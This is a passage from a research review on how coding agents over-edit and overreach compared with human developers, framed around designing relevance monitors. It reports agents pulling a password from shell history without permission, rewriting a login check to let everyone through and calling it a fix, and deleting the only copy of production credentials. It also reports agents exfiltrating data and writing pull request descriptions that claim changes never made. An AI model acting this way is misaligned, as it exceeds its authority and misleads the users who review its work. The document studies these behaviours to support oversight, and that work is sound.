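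|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No consensus, nobody chose bug fix | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| No consensus, somebody chose bug fix | 8.9% | 14.3% |

Production code here means Java files other than tests and examples, and its documentation is mostly comments.

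These shares pool all the lines, so large commits dominate them. In the median commit, 25.0% of the changed lines belonged to the fix (confidence interval 22.2% to 29.2%). Herbold and colleagues add all the disputed lines to the top of the interval, which widens it to 22% to 38%. Between 62% and 78% of the changed lines in a typical bug-fixing commit therefore do something other than fix the bug.

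In production code, the median is 75.0%, with an upper bound of 93% from the same method. The paper gives the lower bound as 60% in one passage and 69% in another, but its results table has 70.6%, so 60% looks like a mistake and 69% to 93% looks like the better range. The abstract's ranges, 17% to 32% for all code and 66% to 87% for production code, don't match the table either. The median is far above the pooled 49.2% because a minority of commits contain a great many lines of comments, reformatting and other changes.

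A monitor that allowed only the lines that repair the bug would flag most of an ordinary developer's commit. Exempting tests and documentation would remove most of those alarms, and would be easy, since Herbold and colleagues recognized test files by their folder names. But the monitor would then miss an agent that weakens a failing test to make it pass. Still, adding a test, as in the date-parser example, was routine for these developers.

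Refactorings and unrelated improvements, which most resemble the unrelated renames in that example, make up about 2% of all changed lines and 4% of changed lines in production code. The true shares may be higher, because the volunteers disagreed most about these lines.

### Lines that people cannot classify

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Judging by the lone dissenting votes on lines with a consensus, Herbold and colleagues estimate that a volunteer mislabeled a production line 9.0% of the time. If p is that error rate, the chance that exactly two of four people slip, which leaves no three-vote majority, is:

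expected share without consensus = 6p²(1 − p)²

With p = 0.09, this comes to about 4% of production lines. The actual share was at least 14.3%, so most of the disputes were real differences of opinion, usually over whether a line belonged to the fix or was a refactoring or an unrelated improvement.

In one common case, a program crashes because it calls a function on a missing object. The developer wraps the call in a check, which indents the call's line. Nothing else on that line changes, so the edit could count as a whitespace change or as part of the fix. Another developer could write the check differently and leave that line untouched.

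Refactoring was also hard to identify automatically. RefactoringMiner, the program that suggested refactoring labels, marked 23,682 lines, and the volunteers agreed that 21.6% of them were part of the bug fix. A monitor that used this version of the tool to catch unrelated cleanup would have been wrong about at least one in five of the lines it flagged. Newer tools may be more accurate, but they would still have to classify lines on which experienced programmers disagree.

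### Counting commits instead of lines

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether a commit was tangled at all. Herzig and Zeller inspected more than 7,000 commits and called one tangled only when they had no doubt, for instance because its message mentioned two bug reports or additional "formatting and cleanup". By this test, 7% to 20% of bug-fixing commits were tangled, depending on the project.

That figure is a loose lower bound. Of 3,047 bug-fixing commits, they judged 298 tangled and 251 clean, and left the other 2,498 undecided, so the true share of tangled commits could in principle be anywhere from 10% to 92%. Among the commits they classified, 54% were tangled, but those commits may not be typical.

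Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen report in *Filtering noise in mixed-purpose fixing commits to improve defect prediction and localization* (2013) that 11% to 39% of fixing commits, depending on the project, also included work beyond the fix. They counted enhancements, restructuring and documentation as extra work.

Herbold and colleagues review two studies by other researchers who counted file changes in bug-fixing commits. Kochhar and colleagues (2014) found that 28% of these changes did not contribute to the fix, and Mills and colleagues (2020) reported 50%. Mills and colleagues had counted every pure addition of code as unrelated to the fix, even when the addition was the repair, so Herbold and colleagues correct the figure to between 32% and 50%.

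| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bug-fixing commits that clearly contain other work | 7–20% | Herzig and Zeller |
| Bug-fixing commits that contain other kinds of change | 11–39% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Bugs whose fix includes refactoring or unrelated improvements in production code | 12–35% | Herbold and colleagues |
| File changes that do not contribute to the fix | 28% | Kochhar and colleagues |
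| File changes that do not contribute to the fix | 32–50% | Mills and colleagues, as corrected |
| Changed lines that do not repair the bug, typical commit | 62–78% | Herbold and colleagues |
| The same, production code only | 7–31% | Herbold and colleagues |

One reason for the spread is that a single unrelated line is enough to make a commit tangled. *FixMiner* (Koyuncu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) prints a Google Web Toolkit commit that adds a warning about an unsupported file type and also corrects "an an application" in a message elsewhere in the file. The printed patch changes 25 lines, and the typo accounts for two of them, the old sentence and the new one. Counted by commit, the whole change is tangled, even though only 8% of the changed lines are unrelated to the warning.

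That effect alone would make the commit figures higher than the line figures, but the highest figure in the table is for lines because the studies use different definitions. Herbold and colleagues count tests and documentation as outside the repair, whereas Herzig and Zeller looked for second tasks and cleanups. When Herbold and colleagues applied a definition similar to Herzig and Zeller's to their own data, they found such work in the fixes for 12% to 35% of bugs, roughly matching the earlier estimates. A fair number of fixes therefore include unrelated work, but it makes up few of the lines.

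The commit figure is a better guide to how often an agent's run will contain an unrelated edit, while the line figure is a better guide to how many alarms a monitor would raise if it checked each change separately.

None of these counts shows how much of a commit the fix needed. Work by Dallmeier, cited by Herzig and Zeller, comes closer. He reduced the bug fixes in two open-source projects to changes that were still enough to pass the tests, and on average only 50% of the changed statements were responsible for the fix. The other half may still have been needed, since tests rarely check everything a fix is supposed to do.

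### Files that change together

Sometimes one edit gives a developer a reason to make another. Change coupling is the tendency of certain files or functions to change in the same commits, which suggests that anyone who edits one should look at the other. Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues (2005), in *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes*, built a tool called ROSE that finds such pairs in a project's history and suggests further places to edit. For a rule of the form "developers who change A also change B", they calculate two numbers:

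support = number of commits that changed both A and B

confidence = support ÷ number of commits that changed A

Their main example comes from Eclipse, a programming environment. Developers had changed a list of preference settings in 11 commits, and in 10 of those they had also changed a properties file. The rule linking the two changes therefore has a support of 10 and a confidence of 91%. This would be a good reason for a monitor to allow an edit to the properties file when a request to add a preference doesn't mention that file.

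The strength of the link depends on which file you start from. The source file that contains the list had changed 40 times, the properties file 69 times, and both together 20 times. So 50% of changes to the source file also involved the properties file, but only 29% of changes to the properties file also involved the source file. *A Study of Language Usage Evolution in Open Source Software* (2011) found a similar imbalance between file types. About 15% of commits to Java files also changed XML files, which often hold configuration, while 32% of commits to XML files also changed Java files.

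Version history can also show links that aren't in the code. In the preferences example, ROSE suggested updating a documentation page with a confidence of 73%. No analysis of the program would connect that page to the preferences code, so a monitor that relied on function calls to determine relevance would flag the edit.

In tests on eight open-source projects, at least one of ROSE's top three suggestions was correct more than 70% of the time. Finding all the related files was much harder. Zimmermann and colleagues report in the 2004 version of the paper that, after an initial change, the tool correctly predicted 26% of the further files to be changed and 15% of the exact functions or variables. A monitor could use change coupling as a reason to allow an edit, but it should not block all edits without it.

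Leaving out a coupled edit can cause a new bug. *GitCF* (2026), which proposes a way to recommend missing edits, gives an example from the database project HBase. A developer upgraded a library but overlooked a rule elsewhere that restricted the allowed versions. An agent asked to upgrade the library would also need to edit that rule.

Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues (2026), in *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes*, looked for such omissions in 17 Apache projects by pairing commits that caused a bug with the commits that later fixed it. In 45.7% of the pairs, the later commit changed at least one file that already existed at the time of the first commit but that the first developer had not changed. Half of these cases involved a single file, and 89.4% involved five or fewer. Rules based on change coupling could have identified 69.7% of the overlooked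 files.

The 45.7% is a share of changes already known to have caused a bug, so it is weak evidence about changes in general. It is probably too high even for those, because bug fixes also include changes besides the fix itself. If the second developer also updated an existing test or changelog, the method counts that file as overlooked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the smallest patch is the safest.

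Tangling distorts the coupling rules too, since unrelated files look coupled if developers keep committing them together. Zimmermann and colleagues ignored changes that affected more than 30 items, and Ramadhanty and colleagues left out commits with more than 30 files, but smaller mixtures pass both filters. Even a reliable rule only describes what developers usually did. If maintainers always update a deployment file along with the parser, the history makes that edit look relevant, but it doesn't mean an agent is allowed to make it.

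### Custom and authority

A tangled commit can consist entirely of authorized work. In Herzig and Zeller's example, the developer had been assigned a fix, a feature and a cleanup, and committed them together. About 73% of the tangled commits they found combined two tasks, and the commit history doesn't always show whether the second was requested. The commit figures therefore probably overstate how much unrequested work developers do. An agent given a single request has no other assignment that its extra edits could belong to.

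Developers may also have more authority than an agent. A maintainer who notices a typo while fixing a bug can decide to correct it too. An agent that makes the same correction relies on the user's implied permission, and the user may not have a maintainer's authority. Herzig and Zeller argue that tangled changes make sense to developers and that projects should not forbid them, but they were writing about people who already had the right to change the code.

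The commits also come from a favorable sample of mature Apache projects with orderly procedures, and Herbold and colleagues warn that closed-source teams may follow stricter rules. Project histories may also leave out extra edits that reviewers rejected or asked the developer to remove. For these reasons, the human figures can't be used to decide how many extra changes to allow agents. Only a study that grades human and agent changes by the same method can show whether agents make more of them.

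Developers don't always disclose the extra work. Nguyen and colleagues found that in 3% to 41% of mixed commits, depending on the project, the message didn't mention the other kinds of change. If an agent doesn't mention an extra edit, the user, unlike a maintainer who made the change themselves, has to find it in the patch before deciding whether to accept it.

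## What coding agents change besides the requested fix

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu graded developers' patches and agents' patches by the same method, which was not possible in the studies of commit histories. For 7,660 runs in which an agent had solved its task, they undid the edits in the finished patch one at a time and checked whether the tests still passed.

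The runs came from 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, all working in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line agent. Of the patches, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and the other 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Most DeepSWE tasks are requests for new features.

### Removing one edit at a time

The researchers first replayed the agent's file edits from its trajectory and recorded which step wrote each line. On SWE-bench Verified, they kept only the runs where the replay exactly reproduced the submitted patch, which were 96.7% of the total.

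They then split each patch into units. A unit is a block of neighboring changed lines in one file, or a whole file if the agent created or deleted it. Each unit counts as code, test, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting. The main score covers only code units because the benchmark resets test files before grading, so removing an agent's test usually can't affect the result.

To grade a unit, the researchers restored its original lines, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task's tests. If the tests failed, the patch needed that unit. Necessity precision is the share of units that pass this check:

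n(u) = 1 if the tests fail without unit u, 0 if they still pass

necessity precision = Σ n(u) ÷ number of units

The worked example is another date parser, parse_date. It raises an error on empty text but must return None, Python's empty value, to pass the task's test. The imagined agent submits four units.

| Unit | When the agent wrote it | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the type of the input | While investigating | Pass | Unneeded |
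| Debugging message | While investigating | Pass | Unneeded |
| Return None for empty text | While writing the fix | Fail | Needed |
| New name for a local variable | In a final pass | Pass | Unneeded |

One unit in four is needed, so the necessity precision is 25%. The agent also wrote a script to reproduce the error but deleted it before submitting, so the script doesn't count toward the score.

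A patch with a single code unit always scores 100%, because removing that unit undoes the whole fix. Half of the developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified are of this kind. Units are removed one at a time, so if an agent adds two checks and either would prevent the crash, both look unneeded, although one has to stay. Because tests have gaps, Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded units as an upper bound on the real excess.

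### Tests, documentation and code

The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers on SWE-bench Verified. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the agents' lines include tests and the developers' lines, as in the earlier SWE-bench averages, do not. Outside test files, the median ratio is 1.09, and for code units alone it is 0.86.

Goel and colleagues count as "extra edits" every test edit they couldn't grade and every other unit that the tests didn't need. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation and 5% comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code, 26% tests and 12% documentation. A monitor that exempted tests and documentation would therefore clear about three quarters of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified but less than two fifths on DeepSWE. Feature requests leave more of the design to the agent, which probably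 explains why more of the extra edits on DeepSWE are code.

Most of the added tests seem worth having. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the code units in the average agent patch are unneeded (a necessity precision of 88.7%), compared with 13.6% in the average developer patch (86.4%). Pooling the units from all patches raises these figures to about 26% for agents and 33% for developers, because large patches count for more and the automatic 100% scores count for less. On DeepSWE, the per-patch averages for unneeded code are 20% for agents and 21.5% for developers.

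Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Agents wrote 83% of it while making the fix, 11% while revising the fix and only 4% while exploring or reproducing the problem. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed would hardly have helped. In the runs where the agent kept editing after that point, the patch had only 2% fewer code units when the tests passed than in its final version.

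Unneeded code is difficult for a relevance monitor to spot when the agent writes it into the repaired function. An additional check there looks just like part of the fix, while a forgotten debugging message obviously isn't.

The amount of unneeded code varied more between models than between harnesses. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and only the three Gemini Flash models left significantly more. Running the same models in other harnesses changed necessity precision by less than two percentage points. The harness made a large difference for reading, so a monitor might need to adjust for the harness when judging reads and for the model when judging edits.

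### What counts as unneeded

The comparison with developers depends on what counts as a needed code unit. Judged by the tests alone, a third of the developers' code units are unneeded. Experienced maintainers wrote that code and their projects accepted it, so much of it presumably does something useful that the tests don't check.

To test whether apparently unneeded units of an agent's patch affected how the program behaved, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short programs that call the changed code and print the results. They ran these programs on the full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developers' fix. Of the 3,559 units they tested, 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error on an unusual input.

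In 35.5% of the cases, the developers' fix behaved like the agent's full patch, so the agent had added something the developers also wanted. In 44.6%, the developers' fix behaved like the patch without the unit, so the agent had changed behavior the developers left alone. Another 8% gave mixed results or matched neither version, and 11.5% showed no difference.

With these results, the researchers could grade the same patches by two further standards.

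| A unit is needed if... | Developers | Agents | Agents minus developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tests fail without it | 86.4% | 88.7% | +2.3 points |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behavior as the developers' fix does | 97.0% | 92.5% | −4.5 points |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behavior at all | 97.0% | 97.8% | +0.8 points |

By the second standard, only 3% of an average developer patch is unneeded, and agents look worse than developers instead of better. (The 3% is a per-patch average. Pooled like the 33%, the figure would be about 5%.)

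That reversal is weaker evidence against agents than it seems, because the second standard uses the developers' fix as the reference for both groups. A developer's unit that changes behavior always matches that reference, while an agent's unit fails if the agent handled an unusual input in a different but reasonable way. The third standard treats both groups alike, and agents do slightly better on it, but it would also accept a harmful change in behavior. Together, the three results don't show that agents add more unneeded code than developers.

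The checks are more useful for estimating how often agents do something the developers didn't. The 44.6% amounts to 1,586 units, or about 10% of all code units in the agents' SWE-bench Verified patches. A typical case might be a date parser that also starts returning None for text it used to reject. Some users would welcome that change, but others would want bad dates to keep causing an error. Goel and colleagues have not yet had people judge which units a reviewer would remove, so the 10% is not a rate of overreach.

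An edit's location is also an unreliable sign of whether it was needed. About 18% of the agents' code units lay outside every function that the developers had changed, but roughly 38% of these were needed to pass the tests. More than half of all the unneeded units were inside functions that the developers had changed too. Even if a monitor had a list of the right functions in advance, blocking edits outside them would stop some necessary edits and miss most of the unneeded ones.

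### Refactoring during a fix

Refactoring is the extra work most likely to annoy a reviewer, because it spreads through code that already worked. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 3,691 agent patches for 128 Java issues, none of which mainly asked for refactoring. The patches came from three harnesses and 12 models of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o generation. Unlike the patches in the over-editing study, they include failed attempts.

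A newer version of RefactoringMiner, the detection tool from the previous section, found at least one refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and in 36.72% of the developers' fixes (47 of 128). Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and developers 1.75. The agents' refactorings covered 73 types and the developers' 46, but this difference doesn't mean much because there were 29 times as many agent patches.

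Some of the agents' refactoring was probably necessary for the fix. About 30% of their patches included refactoring where the developers had also refactored, compared with 17% where the developers had not. Tian and colleagues also had two language models classify each refactoring as necessary or unnecessary for the fix. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 46% as unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 58% as unnecessary. If those classifications are roughly right, a monitor that flagged every refactoring would be wrong about half the time.

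An agent may refactor less than developers because it fails to restructure code when the fix requires it, so a low rate of refactoring isn't necessarily a sign of discipline. Agents' patches that contained refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after adjustment for the model, the task and the size of the patch. In one case, an agent added a parameter to an existing method instead of writing a second version. This left the class without a method that its parent class required, so the code didn't compile. Refactoring was not significantly associated with whether a patch solved the issue.

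### Typical patches and extreme ones

Tian and colleagues open with a pull request from outside their sample. The task was to remove three lines of dead code, but the agent produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. In another pull request, an agent asked to raise a timeout in an unreliable test added so much defensive code that a developer told it to "limit the changes to absolute minimum".

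The researchers picked these cases because they are striking, so the cases don't show how common such changes are. The sample itself contained two extreme patches out of 3,693, or about 0.05%. In both, an agent rolled a whole project back to an older version, which changed 476 files in one case and 111 in the other. Both patches came from the same model and harness working on the same project, so the rate for other agents could be very different.

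Tian and colleagues left the two rollbacks out of their results because RefactoringMiner had wrongly counted them as 1,122 refactorings, compared with 2,429 in all the other patches combined. Including them would have raised the average from 0.66 refactorings per patch to 0.96 but barely changed the share of patches with any refactoring. A couple of enormous patches can therefore raise the average enough to suggest that agents habitually do too much, even when nearly all their patches contain very little refactoring.

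*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread among 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of November 2025. All of them produced larger patches than the developers did, even on tasks the systems solved. The median system changed 122% more lines, close to the ratio in the over-editing study. Four systems exceeded 1,000%, and the highest reached 15,143%.

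Those four left tests or scripts for reproducing the bug in 79% to 100% of the patches that solved their tasks. The percentage increases are also averages of ratios, so a few tiny fixes can dominate them. Submitting a 150-line script with a one-line fix counts as a 15,000% increase, although a reviewer could delete the script in seconds.

A monitor should treat typical and extreme patches differently. Most extra edits are small and resemble the fix, so blocking them would cause many false alarms and prevent little harm. A patch that touches 89 files to remove three lines is easy to detect by its size, without judging whether the edits are relevant. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) similarly suggests counting files and commits, not just changed lines, as early signs of a pull request's scope. But some requests, such as renaming a widely used function, legitimately touch hundreds of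 files, so exceeding a size limit is a better reason to ask the user than to block the patch.

Rare cases still matter because agents open so many pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub as reporting that agents were opening more than 17 million a month in June 2026. At that rate, something that happens once in 2,000 pull requests would happen about 8,500 times a month.

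### Asking for smaller patches

Luo and colleagues found that the leaderboard systems explicitly told to keep changes minimal did not produce smaller patches than those given no such instruction. Their patches were 209% larger than the developers', compared with 191% larger for systems without the instruction. Systems whose instructions only hinted at restraint produced the smallest patches, at 50% larger than the developers'.

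This was a comparison of existing systems, not an experiment, and the systems differed in many other ways. A team might have added the instruction because its agent wrote bloated patches. Other features were more clearly associated with patch size. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches wrote patches 406% larger than the developers', compared with 96% larger for systems that didn't. The 12 systems that solved the most tasks also wrote larger patches than the 12 that solved the fewest.

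*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports more favorable results from comparing the same models with and without an explicit instruction to preserve existing code. Among the open-weight models tested, the instruction reduced unneeded changes and also improved correctness. The tasks were much smaller, though. Most involved a single function with a deliberately inserted fault, so the smallest repair was known in advance. An agent working on a whole repository has to work out the smallest adequate change itself, even when it is instructed to keep changes minimal.

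### Cutting patches afterwards

Another approach is to remove whatever the fix doesn't need after the agent finishes. Goel and colleagues tried this in two ways on SWE-bench Verified patches, using the second standard in the table above to decide which changes were actually unneeded.

In the first, the researchers showed a model a finished patch that it or a closely related model had written, and asked it to justify each block and remove any it couldn't justify. About 66% of the code units it removed were unneeded, but it removed only 36% of all the unneeded units. The removals broke 1.8% of the patches the researchers retested.

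In the second, a program removed each code unit in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. This found 67% of the unneeded units. However, only 46% of what it removed was unneeded, and 11% of the patches no longer solved their tasks. It worked for only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, mostly because the other runs left no separate test command to use.

| Method | Share of removed units that were unneeded | Share of unneeded units removed | Patches broken |
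|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews the patch | 66% | 36% | 1.8% |
| Program removes units and reruns available tests | 46% | 67% | 10.9% |

Both methods could examine the complete patch, and the second could also run tests on it, but more than half of what the second method removed was needed. A monitor that must judge each edit before the patch is finished has neither advantage, so it would probably do worse at blocking everything unnecessary. It would be easier for the monitor to block only what the user wouldn't permit.

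Luo and colleagues trained a small model, RECAP, to rewrite finished patches more concisely. They applied it to the output of four systems and reduced the average excess over the developers' patches from 242% to 4%. The rewriting broke 93 of 1,300 working patches, about 7%, but turned 121 failed patches into working ones. RECAP can repair a patch as well as shorten it, so the gains don't prove that the extra edits caused the failures. When the researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do the same job, the four systems together solved 142 fewer tasks.

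Removing refactorings had a similar effect in the Java study. Tian and colleagues had a model remove the unnecessary refactorings and repair the unsafe ones in patches that had not solved their issues. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share that compiled rose from 19% to 47%, and 16 of 370 patches then passed all the tests.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Pull requests on GitHub show what agents contribute to real projects and how broad their changes are. But they rarely include the user's instructions to the agent, so they usually can't show how much of a change the user asked for.

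*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in early 2025 to 567 human ones by the same developers in the same projects. In a sample of the merged pull requests, 39.9% of the agent-assisted ones had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. The most common combinations paired tests with a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix, so much of the difference may come from agents adding tests, as they also do in the benchmarks. Both groups changed a median of two files, but the agent-assisted pull requests added 48 lines and the human ones 24.

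Larger collections of pull requests don't show that agents change more in general. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, examined 31,268 pull requests from five agents and 6,135 from people. Agents changed a median of three files in one directory, compared with four files in two directories for people. The number of changed lines was nearly the same, at 90 for agents and 88 for people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no uniform pattern across agents. Copilot's pull requests were smaller than human ones, while Claude's were larger than those of the other agents.

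People may give agents narrower tasks than they take on themselves, which would hide any tendency of the agents to do too much. They may also use different agents for different kinds of work. Without the original requests, these studies can't distinguish what the task required from what the agent added.

Documentation is less routine in these pull requests than tests are on the benchmarks. In *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) found that 36.8% of 29,669 agent pull requests that changed code also changed a documentation file. Among merged bug fixes the share was 23.2%, so a monitor that flagged any documentation edit as irrelevant to a bug fix would flag nearly a quarter of them. The paper has no comparable figures for pull requests written by people.

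Maintainers rejected 92 of the 567 agent-assisted pull requests in the study by Watanabe and colleagues, but gave excessive size as the reason for only three. They gave no reason for 59 of the rejections, so size may have mattered more often.

Whether a reviewer notices the extra work depends partly on the pull request's description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic score to compare descriptions with changes in 23,247 agent pull requests and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. The score missed almost half of the mismatches in a sample labeled by hand, so the true rate may be higher. Of 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, the most common fault, and 22.0% left out significant changes. In refactoring tasks, 40.5% left out significant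 changes.

An accurate description helps only if somebody checks the change. Faros AI, a company that analyzes developer activity, found that organizations merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review in their periods of highest AI use than in their periods of lowest use, as *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports. Anthropic also relies on later review as the safeguard for file edits in auto mode, which offers little protection when the code is merged without review.

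## Commands, credentials and services the request does not mention

A reviewer can reject an unwanted edit before it reaches the main branch, but a command can do harm as soon as it runs. An agent could delete a database or send a password to a website before anybody sees a patch.

Ordinary work requires commands that the user never mentions. To fix the date parser from the first section, the agent has to install the project's declared packages before it can run the tests. It might also look up a date library's documentation and commit the fix to a working branch. Each of these steps carries some risk. Installing a package downloads other people's code and may run it, a test suite may start a database, and fetching a documentation page sends a request to an outside server.

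### Commands in real sessions

Baumann and colleagues sorted all 1,996,558 tool calls in their September 2026 release of the SWE-chat logs by type. More than 45% were shell commands, mostly for handling files and for git, the program that manages a project's version history. The table lists the types most likely to reach beyond the project's files. MCP servers are add-ons that connect an agent to other programs and services.

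| Type of call | Examples | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control | git, gh | 208,746 | 10.5% |
| Building and running code | python, npm, cargo, make | 117,014 | 5.9% |
| Network commands | curl, ssh, scp, wget | 31,556 | 1.6% |
| Tools from MCP servers | Whatever the user has installed | 27,327 | 1.4% |
| Web pages and searches | WebFetch, WebSearch | 6,979 | 0.3% |

Network commands and web requests together make up 1.9% of the calls, an average of about two per session. The share of calls that reach an outside server is higher, because package installations, pushes to GitHub and cloud tools such as gcloud are counted under other types. The counts also don't separate installations from test runs, since developers use npm and similar programs for both.

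The counts also don't show whether the user had asked for the command. Users asked for git operations in about 12.6% of prompts, or roughly 29,000, while agents made about 209,000 git calls. Some of the extra calls were probably steps in a requested operation. In others, the agent was checking the state of the repository at the start of a turn, or committing and pushing its work at the end.

None of the studies discussed here measures how often benign work uses a service that the request doesn't name. The SWE-chat counts are the nearest substitute, and they give an upper limit on false alarms from direct network commands and web requests. A monitor that flagged all of these, whether or not the request named the service, would flag 1.9% of the calls in the SWE-chat sessions. If it also flagged every git command, it would flag 12.4%.

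Some commands that the request does not mention are plainly unwelcome. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. A relevance monitor might have flagged these commands, although an agent rewriting a project's installation instructions could have a good reason to test them.

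### A definition of overreach

Qu and colleagues, whose cleanup test appeared in the first section, define an overeager action formally. Let A be the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, and let S be a list of sensitive places, such as SSH keys and the shell history (the record of commands typed earlier). For an action a:

overeager(a) = a is not in A, and (a changes something, or a reads something in S)

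"Something" covers files, running processes, network connections and the version history. Reading an ordinary file never counts, even if the user didn't authorize it, and neither does an action the agent considers but doesn't carry out.

Under the definition, an action can be overreach even if it is needed for the task and relevant to it. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to deploy a service to staging. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, searched the shell history for a database password, wrote it into a settings file and ran the deployment, which succeeded. Each step helped with the request, so a monitor that checks for relevance would probably not have flagged any of them. The agent overreached because it took a password from a sensitive place without permission.

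In another scenario, a test fails with the message "unauthorized" and the user asks the agent to make it pass. Claude Code, this time running Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the login-check function to let everyone through, then reported this as a fix. The edit was relevant to the failing test, but it removed the protection the test was meant to check.

### Tasks with a trap in them

In the benchmark's cleanup scenario, an agent passes the task if it removes a scratch file. Separate rules, called traps, detect overreach, and the most serious is triggered if .env.old, the only copy of the production credentials, disappears. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files, only two of which were trash, so it passed the task and triggered three traps.

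Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios. Experts wrote 101 starting scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach, and a program generated five variants of each by changing features such as the wording, the files and the number of distractions. The researchers tested every candidate with a cautious, a moderate and an overeager script. They kept a scenario only if the agent could finish it without hitting a trap and if the overeager script hit more traps than the cautious one. They discarded five candidates, all duplicates.

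They then tested four products, using six models in total, over about 7,500 runs. The table gives the share of runs that hit at least one trap for the three models they tested in all four products.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

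Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, also running models from their own makers, had rates between 13.8% and 16.9%. The average across all 15 combinations of product and model was 10.8%.

The highest figure, 27.7%, deserves some doubt. The paper reports critical violations in 8.8% of that combination's runs, which would be 44 of 500, but it counts only 14 critical violations. The combination may have had fewer usable runs than stated. Without it, the rates for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI range from 5.4% to 16.9%.

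Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rates to its habit of asking before it continues. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since they had switched off confirmation prompts in every product. In one run, OpenHands deleted a folder without asking, although the folder contained a README marked "do not delete" and a database script that the project had to keep for compliance.

Because the permission prompts were off, the rates describe what agents do when no one has to approve their actions. The benchmark's conditions are therefore closer to those of a user who runs an agent unattended with permission checks disabled than to those of a user who reviews each command, which would prevent some of these actions.

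### Packages, credentials and the network

The researchers also broke the results down by kind of overreach, using a second set of runs on scenarios generated with a different random seed. The rows below cover only credentials, packages, version control and outside services. The Claude Code column appears to come from a single model, GLM-4.6, while the others combine several.

| Kind of overreach | Scenarios | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
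|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting credentials | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| Exposing personal data | 10 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Package overreach | 25 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Lookalike packages | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Git overreach | 30 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% | 1.7% |
| Sending data out | 29 | 3.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probing the network | 15 | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

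The samples are small. Claude Code's 26.7% for credentials is eight of 30 scenarios, and its 20% for packages is five of 25. Still, every product took credentials it shouldn't have in some scenarios. Only Claude Code sent data out or probed the network, and it did each once.

The network figures may be low partly because the benchmark logs only shell commands, the agents' own tool calls and changes to files. Its traps may miss writes that an agent makes to a remote service by another route, a limitation that Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

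Credentials are probably the best case for a rule that ignores whether an action is relevant to the request. The benign and harmful versions of the deployment above would both involve a database password and help with the request, but the password would come from different places. A monitor can check the source directly, by treating the shell history or an SSH key differently from a settings file that belongs to the project. The benchmark's catalogue of 55 types of action works on a similar principle. The eight types ranked as critical include reading SSH keys or cloud credentials, running commands as an administrator and installing system-wide packages with apt.

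Package installations are harder to sort this way. A monitor can settle the routine cases by checking the project's list of dependencies, and deployed checkers make similar exceptions. But a feature sometimes legitimately needs a new dependency, and the install command looks the same whether or not the user would have agreed to the addition.

### Telling the agent what is off limits

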